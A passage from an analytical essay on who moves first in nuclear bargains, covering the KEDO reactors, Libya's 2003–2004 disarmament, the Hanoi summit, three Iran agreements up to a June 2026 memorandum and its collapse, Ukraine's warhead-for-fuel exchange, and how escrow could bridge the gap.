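Two other American negotiators, Mitchell Reiss and Gary Samore, gave Lawrence simpler explanations of North Korea's demand for the reactors. Reiss called them a "shiny new toy" for the regime, and Samore said the North Koreans had explained, roughly, that Kim Il Sung wanted them. Both blamed the collapse on North Korean cheating alone. Lawrence replies that they joined the talks after the reactors had been chosen and that both described how the project would have drawn the two sides together.

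Samore also said the project was meant to give North Korea a reason to accept full inspections, since work would halt if it refused. The same reactor could be both an ordinary conditional reward of this kind and a physical commitment, although Lawrence treats the two as incompatible ways of understanding the deal. North Korea could want the electricity and also want the Americans to have too much at stake to leave.

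The collapse is a poor test of his theory, because the project had hardly begun to bind its builders. A builder's incentive to continue comes from being close to a working plant, when a little more spending would bring a large return, and not from the money already spent by itself. The State Department had put the cost of the two reactors at $4.6 billion, so KEDO still needed more than $2.6 billion when it stopped. South Korea and Japan had also paid most of the costs, and they at first resisted cutting off the oil but then agreed.

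A provider that wants to bind itself in this way has to pay a large share of the cost and get through the early years, when it would still lose little by leaving. American politics made it very difficult for the United States to pay such a share. Senators asked what each country was getting and regarded the reactors as a reward for North Korea's bad behaviour. Senator John McCain objected that North Korea would not even begin dismantling its plants until it had a working $2 billion reactor. The promise was hard to defend in Congress because of the same spending that would have made it credible to North Korea.

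### Libya disarms first

McCain's preferred order, restraint before reward, had its best-known success nine years later. On 19 December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. It wanted an end to the sanctions that had isolated it.

| Date | What Libya gave up | What the United States gave |
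|---|---|---|
| January 2004 | Bomb designs, uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich) and centrifuge parts, flown to the United States | – |
| February 2004 | – | End of the ban on travel to Libya |
| March 2004 | The remaining enrichment equipment and Scud-C missiles, shipped out; fresh highly enriched reactor fuel, flown to Russia | – |
| April 2004 | – | End of most restrictions on trade and investment |
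| June 2004 | – | A liaison office in Tripoli |
| September 2004 | – | Release of about $1.3 billion in frozen assets; end of the remaining emergency sanctions |
| May–June 2006 | – | Full diplomatic relations; removal from the terrorism list |

*Libya's main nuclear and missile steps and the American response.*

By the end of March 2004 Libya had handed over almost every important part of its nuclear programme, and the United States had lifted only the travel ban. Libya was therefore most exposed that spring. Its exposure fell quickly in April and September, as American companies returned and the frozen money became available, but the United States kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism for another two years. Washington was still concerned about terrorism, including an alleged Libyan plot against the Saudi crown prince. The two countries were also carrying out a separate settlement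 over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, with compensation held in a third-party account.

Supporters of the "Libya model" see putting the main benefit last as a test of intentions. They argue that a government that has really decided to disarm can do so in months, while one that wants a reward for every small step is probably trying to keep its weapons. Early relief helps the recipient's economy recover, which gives it less reason to finish disarming. If the equipment leaves first, the provider has little to lose and need not worry about a restart. Kerr (2004) reports in *U.S. Unveils Offer At North Korea Talks* that the Bush administration had likewise refused at first to "reward" North Korea for dismantlement. In April 2018 Bolton, by then Trump's national security adviser, said he had the Libya model in mind for North Korea.

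Libya was an unusually easy case. It had no nuclear weapons and no working enrichment plant, and much of its equipment was still in boxes. So it could disarm before a long delay in benefits became a problem, and it gave up less than North Korea would have. A country with dozens of bombs and a decade of dismantling ahead could not follow the same timetable.

In November 2009, even Libya refused to let a Russian aircraft collect its last highly enriched uranium, which was in spent reactor fuel, and complained that it had not received the rewards it expected. US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks describe the dispute. Libya released the fuel a month later.

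### Gaddafi's overthrow

In March 2011, during an uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, the United States and its allies began bombing his forces under a UN resolution to protect civilians. That month, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. Rebels killed Gaddafi in October. Miller's CNAS commentary lists the intervention among the American decisions that made nonproliferation promises less credible, since Gaddafi had given up his weapons programmes in exchange for sanctions relief and informal security assurances.

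The United States had lifted the main sanctions on Libya and restored relations by 2006, five years before the uprising. Libya complained about how much it received, but the central exchange took place, so this failure differed from one in which the promised benefits never arrived. In 2011 Gaddafi lost his security, which the deal had covered only informally. The allies intervened because he was attacking the rebels, and they had no dispute with him over nuclear compliance.

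Changing the order of sanctions relief would not have helped Gaddafi. If Washington had lifted every sanction in December 2003, before Libya shipped out any centrifuges, he would have been just as vulnerable in 2011. Disarming more slowly might have helped, but only if he had kept enough of the programme to build a bomb, or to make others believe he could. Little of the programme worked, so it is far from certain that he could have done either.

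Later recipients may care less about the distinction than about the outcome. A government that fears for its survival will count losing a deterrent among the risks of a deal, and receiving the benefits promptly does not reduce that risk. It may also doubt any written guarantee, because a later government of the providing country could decide that the recipient's subsequent conduct justifies an attack. When Bolton invoked Libya in 2018, North Korea objected angrily and threatened to cancel the first summit with Trump.

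### Hanoi

At that summit, held in Singapore in June 2018, Trump and Kim Jong Un agreed to seek new relations and "complete denuclearization", but did not settle who would do what first. The State Department maintained that North Korea's path to prosperity ran through "the gate of denuclearization". South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, proposed to match disarmament with shared infrastructure, including railways through North Korea to the Eurasian mainland at an estimated cost of $35 billion. Lawrence sees these projects as successors to the KEDO reactors, because the neighbours would have had their own money and trade at stake in the North.

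Shortly before the second summit, held in Hanoi in February 2019, the US envoy Stephen Biegun suggested a phased approach. Lawrence cites anonymous reports that the Americans considered exempting inter-Korean construction projects from sanctions if North Korea dismantled Yongbyon. The two leaders left without an agreement and gave different explanations.

Trump said that North Korea had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety" in exchange for giving up only part of its nuclear programme. Hours later North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said it had asked for partial relief. He said it wanted the Security Council to lift the civilian provisions of five of the Council's eleven sanctions resolutions, all five from 2016 and 2017. In return, North Korea would permanently dismantle the plutonium and uranium plants at Yongbyon with American experts present, and it offered to commit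 in writing to halting nuclear and long-range missile tests.

Trump's and Ri's accounts conflict less than they seem to. American officials confirmed that North Korea had not asked for an end to the arms embargo, but the five resolutions contained most of the sanctions that hurt its economy, including bans on exports of coal, textiles and seafood. Trump's description was therefore roughly right about the economic importance of the sanctions, and Ri's about their number. The officials also said that North Korea had been unclear about which plants at Yongbyon it would close.

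The United States wanted more than Yongbyon. Trump said the Americans had raised other nuclear sites, and that the North Koreans seemed surprised the Americans knew about them. According to a Reuters report that Lawrence cites, he also gave Kim a paper calling on him to hand over his nuclear weapons. This was close to the order used with Libya, except that North Korea already had the bomb. Accounts of the breakdown differ in detail, but Lawrence finds that nearly all say the United States returned to demanding disarmament before rewards.

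Each side had reason to fear the sequence the other proposed. If North Korea had surrendered its weapons first, it would have had no deterrent while it waited for sanctions relief. If the United States had accepted the Yongbyon offer, North Korea would have regained much of its trade while keeping its weapons and any enrichment plants elsewhere. American officials argued that the extra income would in effect pay for more weapons.

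The relief would also have been hard to take back. The United States can restore its own sanctions, but China or Russia could veto a new Security Council resolution to restore the UN's. In March 2019 Choe Son Hui, a North Korean vice foreign minister, said that Trump had been open to easing sanctions on the condition that they return if North Korea resumed its nuclear work, and that his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, and Bolton had stood in the way. Pompeo disputed her account of their conduct. That condition would have reduced the American risk without requiring North Korea to disarm completely first, but it would have left the hidden plants and existing weapons for a later deal.

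## What do the Iran agreements show about when to pay?

Choe described sanctions relief that would lapse if North Korea resumed its nuclear work. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar condition, and the United States had left it nine months before the Hanoi summit. Iran and the United States have made three nuclear deals, each with a different schedule for Iran's benefits. Under an interim deal of 2013, Iran received money in instalments while it complied. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran would get sanctions relief only after inspectors had confirmed its main nuclear steps. Under a memorandum of June 2026, the United States let Iran sell oil within days of signing and left the nuclear terms to later talks.

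The nuclear talks mainly concerned enriched uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Enrichment gets easier as it proceeds, so a state that has reached 20% has already done most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. It can undo some of that work by diluting the uranium with less enriched material (down-blending).

| | 2013 interim deal | 2015 agreement | 2026 memorandum |
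|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's first nuclear steps | Stop enriching to 20%; dilute or convert the existing stock | Export most enriched uranium, remove two-thirds of its centrifuges, disable a reactor | Leave the programme as it was |
| First benefits | $4.2 billion in instalments; some trade | Oil sales, banking and frozen funds | Oil sales; end of a naval blockade |
| When the benefits came | During the restraint | After the IAEA confirmed the first steps | Before any new nuclear restraint |
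| How long it lasted | Two years, until the 2015 agreement replaced it | A little over two years, until the United States left | About three weeks |

*The order of payment in three agreements with Iran.*

### Instalments in 2013

Iran negotiated the interim deal, called the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect in January 2014 and was set to last six months. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and agreed to dilute half of its roughly 200 kg of near-20% uranium and convert the other half to an oxide, which is harder to enrich further. IAEA inspectors visited its enrichment plants daily.

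In return, Iran got back $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue, which sanctions had locked up in foreign banks. The money came in eight instalments. Six, of $550 million each, had fixed dates, the last on the final day of the six months. The other two, of $450 million each, depended on IAEA inspectors confirming first that Iran had diluted half of the uranium due for dilution, and later that it had diluted the rest.

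Only 21% of the money depended directly on dilution, but the providers could have stopped any payment, and none was larger than 13% of the total. They also kept their main sanctions on oil and banking, which American officials estimated were costing Iran about $5 billion a month. Iran therefore had much more to gain from a final agreement than from taking an instalment and leaving the deal.

Inspectors could weigh the uranium and report within days, so the detection lag was short. Iran could have enriched the diluted uranium again, but that would have taken time, and the inspectors would have seen it.

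Iran finished the dilution on schedule. The seven governments missed their July deadline for a final agreement, so they extended the interim deal several times, and Iran kept receiving about $700 million a month, the same average rate as before. For a year the deal resembled Spaniel's model of continuing payments. The exchange was modest, though, because Iran kept its enrichment plants and the providers kept most of their sanctions.

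### Inspection before relief in 2015

In July 2015 the same governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. This time Iran had to complete its first nuclear steps before it received the main benefits. It put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage under IAEA seal, shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. On 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. The United States and the European Union lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day, and the UN's earlier sanctions resolutions lapsed.

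Iran was most exposed just before the IAEA reported, when it had given up its uranium and received almost nothing new in return. But it did most of the work in about three months, so it was not exposed for long. A single large reward on completion gave it a reason to hurry, while North Korea slowed down at Yongbyon whenever the fuel was late. Governments can also lift sanctions on the day an inspector reports, whereas the six parties needed years to deliver a million tonnes of fuel oil.

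Sanctions relief was slow to reach Iran. Its oil exports roughly doubled within a year, but most large international banks stayed away. The United States still had sanctions on Iran over terrorism and human rights, and banks feared breaking them by accident. In April 2016 the governor of Iran's central bank complained that his country had gained "almost nothing". Iran's national airline ordered about 100 aircraft from Airbus and had received three when the United States left the agreement.

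### Was the 2015 agreement front-loaded?

American critics, including Donald Trump, objected that Iran got its money at the start in exchange for limits that would expire. Defenders replied that Iran got no sanctions relief until the IAEA had confirmed its nuclear steps. They were counting the physical steps, which Iran had carried out before Implementation Day, and by that measure the deal was back-loaded. But Iran had also promised to keep its enrichment and stockpile within limits for up to 15 years, and nearly all of that time remained on Implementation Day.

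The benefits also came in two forms. One was frozen money. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion of it. Iran would keep this money even if it broke the deal a year later, so the money gave it little reason to keep complying. The other was permission to trade, which benefited Iran only while it lasted. The critics' complaint is therefore much stronger about the money than about the trade.

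The providers could have released the frozen money over several years, as they had in 2013. That would have given Iran a continuing reason to comply but left it more exposed to what happened next.

When Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran's oil exports then fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than 500,000. Iran could not get back the trade or the uranium it had shipped out, but it kept whatever frozen money it had already brought home. The early payment that critics disliked had protected Iran against an American default.

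Iran's other protection was its ability to resume the nuclear work it had limited. It stayed within the limits for a year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade. From May 2019 it exceeded them in steps, usually about sixty days apart, and said it would reverse each step if the relief returned. In 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, and by June 2025 it had a reported 440.9 kg at that level. This expansion was much easier because the providers had allowed Iran to store its surplus centrifuges instead of destroying them.

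### Snapback

The providers had a further safeguard called snapback. If a party to the 2015 agreement notified the Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western government could restore the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections. The Americans did not have this safeguard at Hanoi.

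Snapback reduced the risk to the countries providing benefits, but not to Iran, which had no comparable way to restore the benefits it lost. Iran could complain to a joint commission, but no procedure could make the United States readmit Iranian oil or reassure a nervous bank. The agreement let Iran stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, so Iran's main remedy was to resume the nuclear work the deal was meant to prevent.

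The United States tried to use the procedure for restoring UN sanctions in 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement. Most of the Security Council held that it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned at the end of September. By then Iran had far exceeded the agreement's nuclear limits. Iran argued that it was responding to the American breach, but the procedure did not require anyone to establish who had broken the agreement first.

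Snapback was also due to expire in October 2025. The three European governments could use it before then or lose it, which left less time for talks. Once they had used it, they could no longer offer to hold it back in exchange for inspections.

### Who should go first in 2025?

Trump reopened negotiations with Iran in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025) describes a three-stage plan that Iran presented at the first meeting in April.

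| Stage | Iran's step | The American step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower enrichment temporarily to 3.67% | Unfreeze Iranian funds and allow oil exports |
| 2 | End high-level enrichment for good, readmit the IAEA, accept surprise inspections | Lift some sanctions and persuade the Europeans not to use snapback |
| 3 | Send its highly enriched uranium to another country | Lift the remaining sanctions, with the approval of Congress |

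*Iran's proposal of April 2025.*

The United States refused to lift any sanctions until Iran had destroyed or exported its highly enriched uranium. Iran wanted to keep the uranium until the end in case Washington failed to carry out the first two stages.

The first stage of Iran's plan favored Iran, although the plan looked like action for action. Iran could have gone back to 60% enrichment quickly, while the United States could not have recovered money that Iran had spent. Inspectors would have returned only in the second stage. The American sequence had the opposite fault, since Iran would first have given up its best bargaining chip to a government that had already broken one agreement. Neither side proposed trading the stockpile in parts, although uranium is easy to divide. Iran could, for example, have exported 40 kg for each tranche of frozen money released.

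On 13 June, two days before the sixth round of talks, Israel attacked Iran. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites just over a week later. According to the Carnegie Endowment, many Iranians believed Washington had used the talks as cover. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the inspectors lost track of the uranium.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's traded oil passes, and the US Navy blockaded Iranian ports. After a ceasefire in April, Pakistan and Qatar mediated a 14-paragraph memorandum, which the US and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. It declared the war over and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal.

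Iran and the United States argued until the end of the talks about when Iran would be paid. Axios' *What's in the Iran deal Trump says he's ready to sign* reports that Iran insisted on receiving some money at signing, while the Americans wanted to release it in installments as Iran complied.

An American official read the text aloud to reporters, and Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* is a transcript. Three paragraphs set the order of the benefits:

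- **Paragraph 10** covers oil. The Treasury was to issue export waivers "immediately upon the signing of this MOU and until the termination of sanctions".
- **Paragraph 11** covers frozen funds. The United States would make them "fully available for use" to Iran "upon the implementation of the MOU", by procedures to be agreed "during the negotiations".
- **Paragraph 13** covers the start of talks on a final deal. They were "subject to the beginning of the implementation" of the paragraphs on ending the war, the blockade, the strait, the oil waivers and the frozen funds. The talks would then deal "exclusively" with the other paragraphs.

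Paragraph 13 required the United States to begin delivering benefits before Iran would discuss its nuclear programme, and to keep delivering them during the talks. It also limited the talks to the other paragraphs, so the United States could not offer the oil or the frozen funds in exchange for nuclear steps.

Paragraphs 11 and 13 are hard to reconcile. The talks could not start until the United States had begun to release the funds, but the two sides were to agree during the talks on how to release them. Either government could have cited this problem as a reason to wait, but negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 June without resolving it.

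Iran's nuclear obligations were much vaguer. Iran repeated an old promise not to build nuclear weapons and agreed to maintain the "status quo" of its programme until there was a final deal. The United States would meanwhile impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The parties would settle the fate of the enriched uranium later, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. They would do this on the same schedule as the end of sanctions, but they had not written that schedule, which would have contained the main exchange.

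The shipping terms were more precise. Iran would let commercial ships through the strait free of charge for 60 days, and the United States would end its blockade within 30 days, easing it in proportion to the traffic Iran restored. Both sides could check progress by counting ships, as the six parties had counted fuel rods. The memorandum therefore tied each side's steps to the other's at sea, but it granted the oil waivers at the start and set no date for the nuclear steps.

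### Payment only for performance?

American officials described a different order. On 12 June, one said Iran would get sanctions relief, frozen assets and other financial incentives only for verified compliance, not at signing, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026). Three days later, Vice President JD Vance, who had helped negotiate the memorandum, said relief would follow if Iran acted to eliminate its stockpile and accepted inspections, in interviews quoted in The Express Tribune's *No funds without compliance, says Vance* (2026). On 18 June he told reporters, "They don't get anything unless they change their behavior."

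ABC News' *VP Vance says Iran will only financially benefit* (2026) pointed out that Vance's claim contradicted paragraph 10. Vance replied that Iran had made "very concrete nuclear commitments", including to destroy its highly enriched uranium, but the text committed Iran only to agree on how to deal with the uranium.

Vance's statements about the frozen funds were better supported. He said on 15 June that the United States had released no money. On the day the 60 days began, he said that negotiators had not decided how much to release, when or how, and that he had heard totals of more than $100 billion or even $200 billion (Xinhua's *Key takeaways from Vance on U.S.-Iran peace deal* (2026)). The largest benefits were still under American control or only promised, including a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion.

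In *The U.S.-Iran MoU*, the arms control analysts Lincy and Caves (2026) made the most detailed case against the order of steps in the memorandum. They noted that the 2013 deal had required Iran to start diluting its 20% uranium at once, while the memorandum required no action on a larger and more dangerous stock, enough for 10 to 15 weapons if enriched further. If the talks failed, Iran would keep the uranium and the oil money, which it could spend on missiles and drones. They also doubted that Washington would easily find the will to restore a blockade after sending the ships home.

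In *'Iran just basically put its wish list into this'* (Osmonbekov, 2026), nuclear weapons specialist Andrea Stricker describes another flaw in the status quo clause. The IAEA had been unable to verify the stockpile for a year, and the clause left that unchanged, so the United States had accepted a freeze without a way to detect a breach. Stricker would have made the inspectors' return a condition of the memorandum itself.

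The administration's best reply was that it had lifted the blockade and allowed oil sales in exchange for the passage of ships through the strait, which the world economy needed at once, and that the nuclear exchange could follow. By that account, the oil waivers were not an early reward for nuclear restraint. But American officials did not keep the two exchanges separate. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the oil licence on 22 June, he said Iran had committed both to free transit and to admitting IAEA inspectors (The Express Tribune's *US authorizes Iranian oil sales amid talks on final peace deal* (2026)).

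Two days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied any plan to give inspectors access to the bombed sites or the nuclear material, and said the final agreement would settle the matter. The head of the IAEA insisted the same day that inspections would take place. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport 2026) records both statements. As soon as a benefit had been delivered, the parties disagreed about what the recipient had promised, as they had over sampling in North Korea.

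### An oil licence that few could use

The Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), signed the licence on 21 June and published it the next day. OFAC's *General License X* (2026) allowed companies to produce, ship, insure and buy Iranian oil until 21 August. They could use tankers under US sanctions, pay in dollars and even import the oil into the United States.

Jassem (2026), in *Iranian crude exports, war, sanctions and signs of a fragile recovery*, estimated that the licence could free $9 billion worth of stranded oil. Experts quoted by the Wall Street Journal thought that unrestricted oil sales could bring Iran more than $60 billion a year, or about $10 billion in 60 days.

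Few new buyers came forward. Bessent said on 30 June that Iran had found none outside China, because others feared the consequences (Sputnik's *Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver* (2026)). China had been buying Iranian oil for years without a licence, so the end of the blockade mattered more for those sales than the Treasury's permission.

Just Security's *Decoding the Treasury Department's Actions on Iran* (2026) explains why a refiner could follow the licence and still face prosecution or a lawsuit. The licence did not protect anyone who dealt with the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces that the United States lists as a foreign terrorist organisation. The Guards are deeply involved in the oil industry, and the Treasury treats Iran's national oil company as their agent or affiliate. In May, the Treasury had also warned that cooperating with the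 Iranian authority that regulated passage through the strait might count as supporting the Guards.

Other sanctions come from acts of Congress. The State Department can waive them, but there was no sign that it had. Britain and the European Union had their own sanctions, which an American licence could not lift. In 2016, by contrast, the United States and the European Union had eased their sanctions together.

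The licence also lasted only two months, and OFAC could revoke it without notice. Analysts quoted in *Asia treads cautiously on Iranian oil exports despite US sanctions waiver* (Mukherji, 2026) said that refiners in India, Japan and South Korea had already found oil elsewhere and thought two months was too little time to meet the legal requirements. Paragraph 10 had promised waivers until sanctions ended, which would have given refiners more time.

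In a hypothetical example, a refiner might save $5 a barrel by buying Iranian oil, but lose $45 a barrel in legal costs, replacement supplies and American business if Washington revokes the licence before the purchase is complete. The purchase is worthwhile only if the chance of revocation is below 10%. After 2018, few company lawyers would have estimated the risk to be that low.

Iran could offer a bigger discount, but then it would be paying for a risk that the United States had created. Being able to revoke a benefit reduces the provider's exposure and also makes the benefit worth less to the recipient from the first day. This matters most when private companies have to act on the benefit. The 2013 instalments avoided much of this problem because Iran received its own money, and no refiner had to risk money on what would happen over the next six months.

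On 7 July OFAC revoked the licence after attacks on three tankers in the strait (CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* (2026)). The licence had lasted 16 days. At $60 billion a year, Iran could have earned at most about $2.6 billion from oil in that time, much of it from Chinese buyers who had not needed the licence.

Companies had until 17 July to wind down their deals. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) barred new purchases and loading, and required any payment to a sanctioned party to go into a blocked account in the United States. An Iranian seller might therefore deliver its oil and never receive the money, and Just Security notes that the seller could then sue the buyer for breach of contract in a foreign court. Later in July the Treasury sanctioned ships and companies for the kind of trade it had permitted two weeks earlier.

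Some of these obstacles would have been easy to remove. Just Security suggests waivers from the State Department, a stated policy of not prosecuting dealings with the Guards, coordination with other governments and a longer wind-down. The provider would give up little by allowing a longer wind-down. If companies were guaranteed six months to complete signed deals, the United States could still stop new sales overnight, but refiners would no longer risk being caught mid-shipment.

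### The return to fighting

The ceasefire had begun to fail before the Treasury revoked the licence. In late June Iran attacked ships using a route near the coast of Oman, outside Iranian waters, and the United States retaliated. The memorandum required Iran to use its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage, but left the future administration of the strait to talks between Iran and Oman. Iran wanted ships to coordinate their passage with Tehran, and the United States wanted a free waterway.

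American forces struck Iran on 7 and 8 July, and Iran fired missiles and drones at US facilities in four neighbouring countries. From 11 July the United States bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row. Trump declared the memorandum "over" on 8 July. A few days later he said it had been "built to test" Iran and that Iran had failed, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the United States of violating it (Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026)).

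A provider can learn from giving a small early benefit, as in Watson's model of starting small, but only if the benefit tempts an untrustworthy partner to break the promise that matters. The attacks showed that Iran would fight for control of the strait even if it meant losing its oil licence. They showed little about whether Iran would have diluted its uranium in return for sanctions relief, because no one had asked it to.

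The 60 days ended on 17 August without a final deal or an extension. Iran denied that the memorandum had given it a binding deadline (Prensa Latina, *Iran denies memorandum with US establishes 60-day deadline*, 2026). The text allowed "a maximum of 60 days", which the parties could extend by mutual consent. According to Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026), both governments had broken the ceasefire, and their exchanges through mediators had hardly touched on nuclear issues. Trump said the naval blockade was in full force and announced a campaign of "Economic Warfare".

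There is only weak evidence that the memorandum failed because the United States provided benefits first. The parties never reached the nuclear exchange, so neither had the chance to default on it. Their dispute was over the strait, and Iran might have attacked the ships just as readily without an oil licence, or perhaps sooner, because it would have had less to lose. The case also does not show that providing benefits later would have worked, since Iran had refused that order in 2025 and might not have signed.

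The United States lost little by giving benefits early, because it had kept the frozen funds and could restore both the blockade and the sanctions. Iran could close the strait again and still had its uranium. As in the earlier example where each side could undo 80% of its steps, neither side risked much, and very little of the deal survived the first serious quarrel. The 2013 deal is better evidence on sequencing, because the parties completed the planned exchange. But they were not at war then, so comparing the two deals can't isolate the effect of the order.

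### The position in December 2026

In the autumn, Vance wrote to the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council to propose direct talks. Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need for a meeting. On 12 November, after his party lost ground in the midterm elections, Trump told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters. He said the United States did not need a deal because "we've got their money" and the strait too (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)).

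Iran still wants the United States to move first. On 5 December Araghchi said that Iran's demands were those in the June memorandum and that some of them overlapped with American ones (People's Daily's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). In an interview reported the next day, he said that Washington could earn Iran's trust either by meeting its seven demands or by taking smaller confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks to begin (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). Under the second option, the first American concession could be smaller than the one in June.

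Meanwhile, inspectors still cannot see the uranium. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA described regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran is storing uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The complex also contains an enrichment plant that inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked in June 2025. They still have not seen it, and the agency does not know whether it survived the bombing.

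## Can simultaneous exchange or escrow spare both sides from going first?

The United States and Iran have each insisted that the other move first. Two sides can avoid that dispute by delivering at the same time, or by having a third party hold what they owe each other. Ukraine and Russia tried simultaneous delivery in the 1990s, and it worked for the goods they could ship by rail.

### Ukraine's warheads for Russian fuel

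When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. The highly enriched uranium inside them was valuable because Russia could dilute it and make it into reactor fuel. On 14 January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement, under which Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and Russia would send back fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations. The presidents agreed to "simultaneous actions" (National Security Archive, *January 14 Trilateral Statement*, 1994).

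An annex set the quantities for the first ten months. Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine was to deliver at least 200 warheads. Ukrainian monitors would watch the Russians take the warheads apart. The United States would advance Russia $60 million because, as Pifer (2011) explains in *The Trilateral Process*, Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of money and had to start paying for the fuel almost at once. The advance cost Washington little, since it came out of what the Americans already owed Russia for uranium, and it removed a likely cause of delay.

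In February the two governments agreed on monthly schedules. The first 60 warheads left Ukraine in March, and the fuel began to arrive in April, after the Ukrainians complained that the Russians were slow. So Ukraine went first, but with only about 3% of its strategic warheads. The shipments continued through quarrels over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. The last two trains left on 31 May 1996, a day before the deadline that Ukraine's president had accepted in a private letter.

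Ukraine had less success with its shorter-range, tactical warheads. In early 1992 Russia took them all back, before the two sides had settled any compensation. Russia later wrote off $400–520 million of Ukraine's energy debt in return, but only as part of the deal over the strategic warheads. In May 1996 a dispute over that write-off threatened to stop the final trains carrying warheads to Russia. If the dispute had begun a month later, Ukraine would have had no warheads left to withhold.

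Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The Trilateral Statement had required these assurances only once Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The signatures still came almost 18 months before the last warheads left, so the order of steps was not the main problem. A promise not to attack has no end date, so no schedule could have made Russian restraint in 2014 simultaneous with the shipment of warheads in 1995.

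The Americans had also kept the promises weak. Secretary of State James Baker accepted the idea only if the assurances repeated existing commitments. Neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration wanted a treaty, which would have needed the Senate's consent. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for "guarantee" and "assurance", so American negotiators stated for the record that it carried the weaker English meaning, "assurance". The signatories had to consult each other if a question arose about the commitments. Russia broke its promises by annexing Crimea in 2014 and again by launching its full-scale invasion in 2022 (Polskie Radio, *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal*, 2025).

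Ukraine probably could not have kept a working deterrent instead. Many of the missiles and warheads were near the end of their service life, and Pifer judges that the new state could hardly have afforded to keep them. Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in storage. Ukraine might have used a slower handover to press for a treaty, but few people at the time expected a major war with Russia.

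### How escrow works

Parallel delivery is impossible when one side's step takes much longer than the other's, or when neither can divide what it owes. Escrow can bridge the gap. Suppose a provider has promised $500 million for the removal of an enrichment plant:

1. The provider pays the money to a holder, such as a bank in a third country, and gives up control over it.
2. The parties write down the release condition, for instance that all the plant's centrifuges have left the country by a certain date.
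3. A verifier, such as the IAEA, inspects the site and reports whether the recipient has met the condition.
4. If it has, the holder pays the recipient. If the deadline passes first, the holder returns the money to the provider.
5. If the parties dispute the report, an arbitrator decides, or the holder follows a default rule that they agreed on at the start.

The default rule can determine which side has more leverage. If the escrow holder needs both sides' consent to pay, either side can block the payment. If the money goes back to the provider at the deadline, the provider gains by delaying the inspectors. If the recipient gets the money unless someone proves a violation, the recipient gains by obstructing the inspectors.

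With the money on deposit, the recipient no longer has to worry that the provider will run short of funds, lose a vote in its legislature or change its mind. The provider doesn't have to pay for a plant that is still standing. Both now depend on the verifier and the holder. In the earlier example, the recipient loses 60 by closing its plant for good and gains 100 from the benefits, so it should go ahead only if it has at least a 60% chance of receiving them. If there is a 90% chance that the verifier reports honestly and a 90% chance that the holder then pays, the recipient's chance is 81%, but if each figure is 75%, its chance falls to 56% and it should refuse. Escrow makes the recipient safer only if the verifier and the holder together are more reliable than the provider alone.

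Escrow offers no protection after the holder releases the benefit. If the recipient can then undo 80% of its restraint, the provider could still lose 40. Some benefits also don't suit escrow. A third country can store money, fuel or uranium, but a permission to trade remains under the control of the government that grants it.

Three arrangements involving Iran and Libya came close to this pattern, though each left out part of it.

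| | Uranium in Turkey (2010) | Lockerbie account (2003) | Qatar accounts (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 1,200 kg of Iran's low-enriched uranium | $2.7 billion from Libya | About $6 billion of Iran's oil revenue |
| Holder | Turkey | Bank for International Settlements | Banks in Qatar |
| Condition for release | Return to Iran if others broke the terms; handover to the providers not settled | End of UN sanctions, US sanctions and the terrorism listing | Approved humanitarian purchases |
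| Who controlled the condition | Iran, for the return | Security Council; United States | United States and Qatar |
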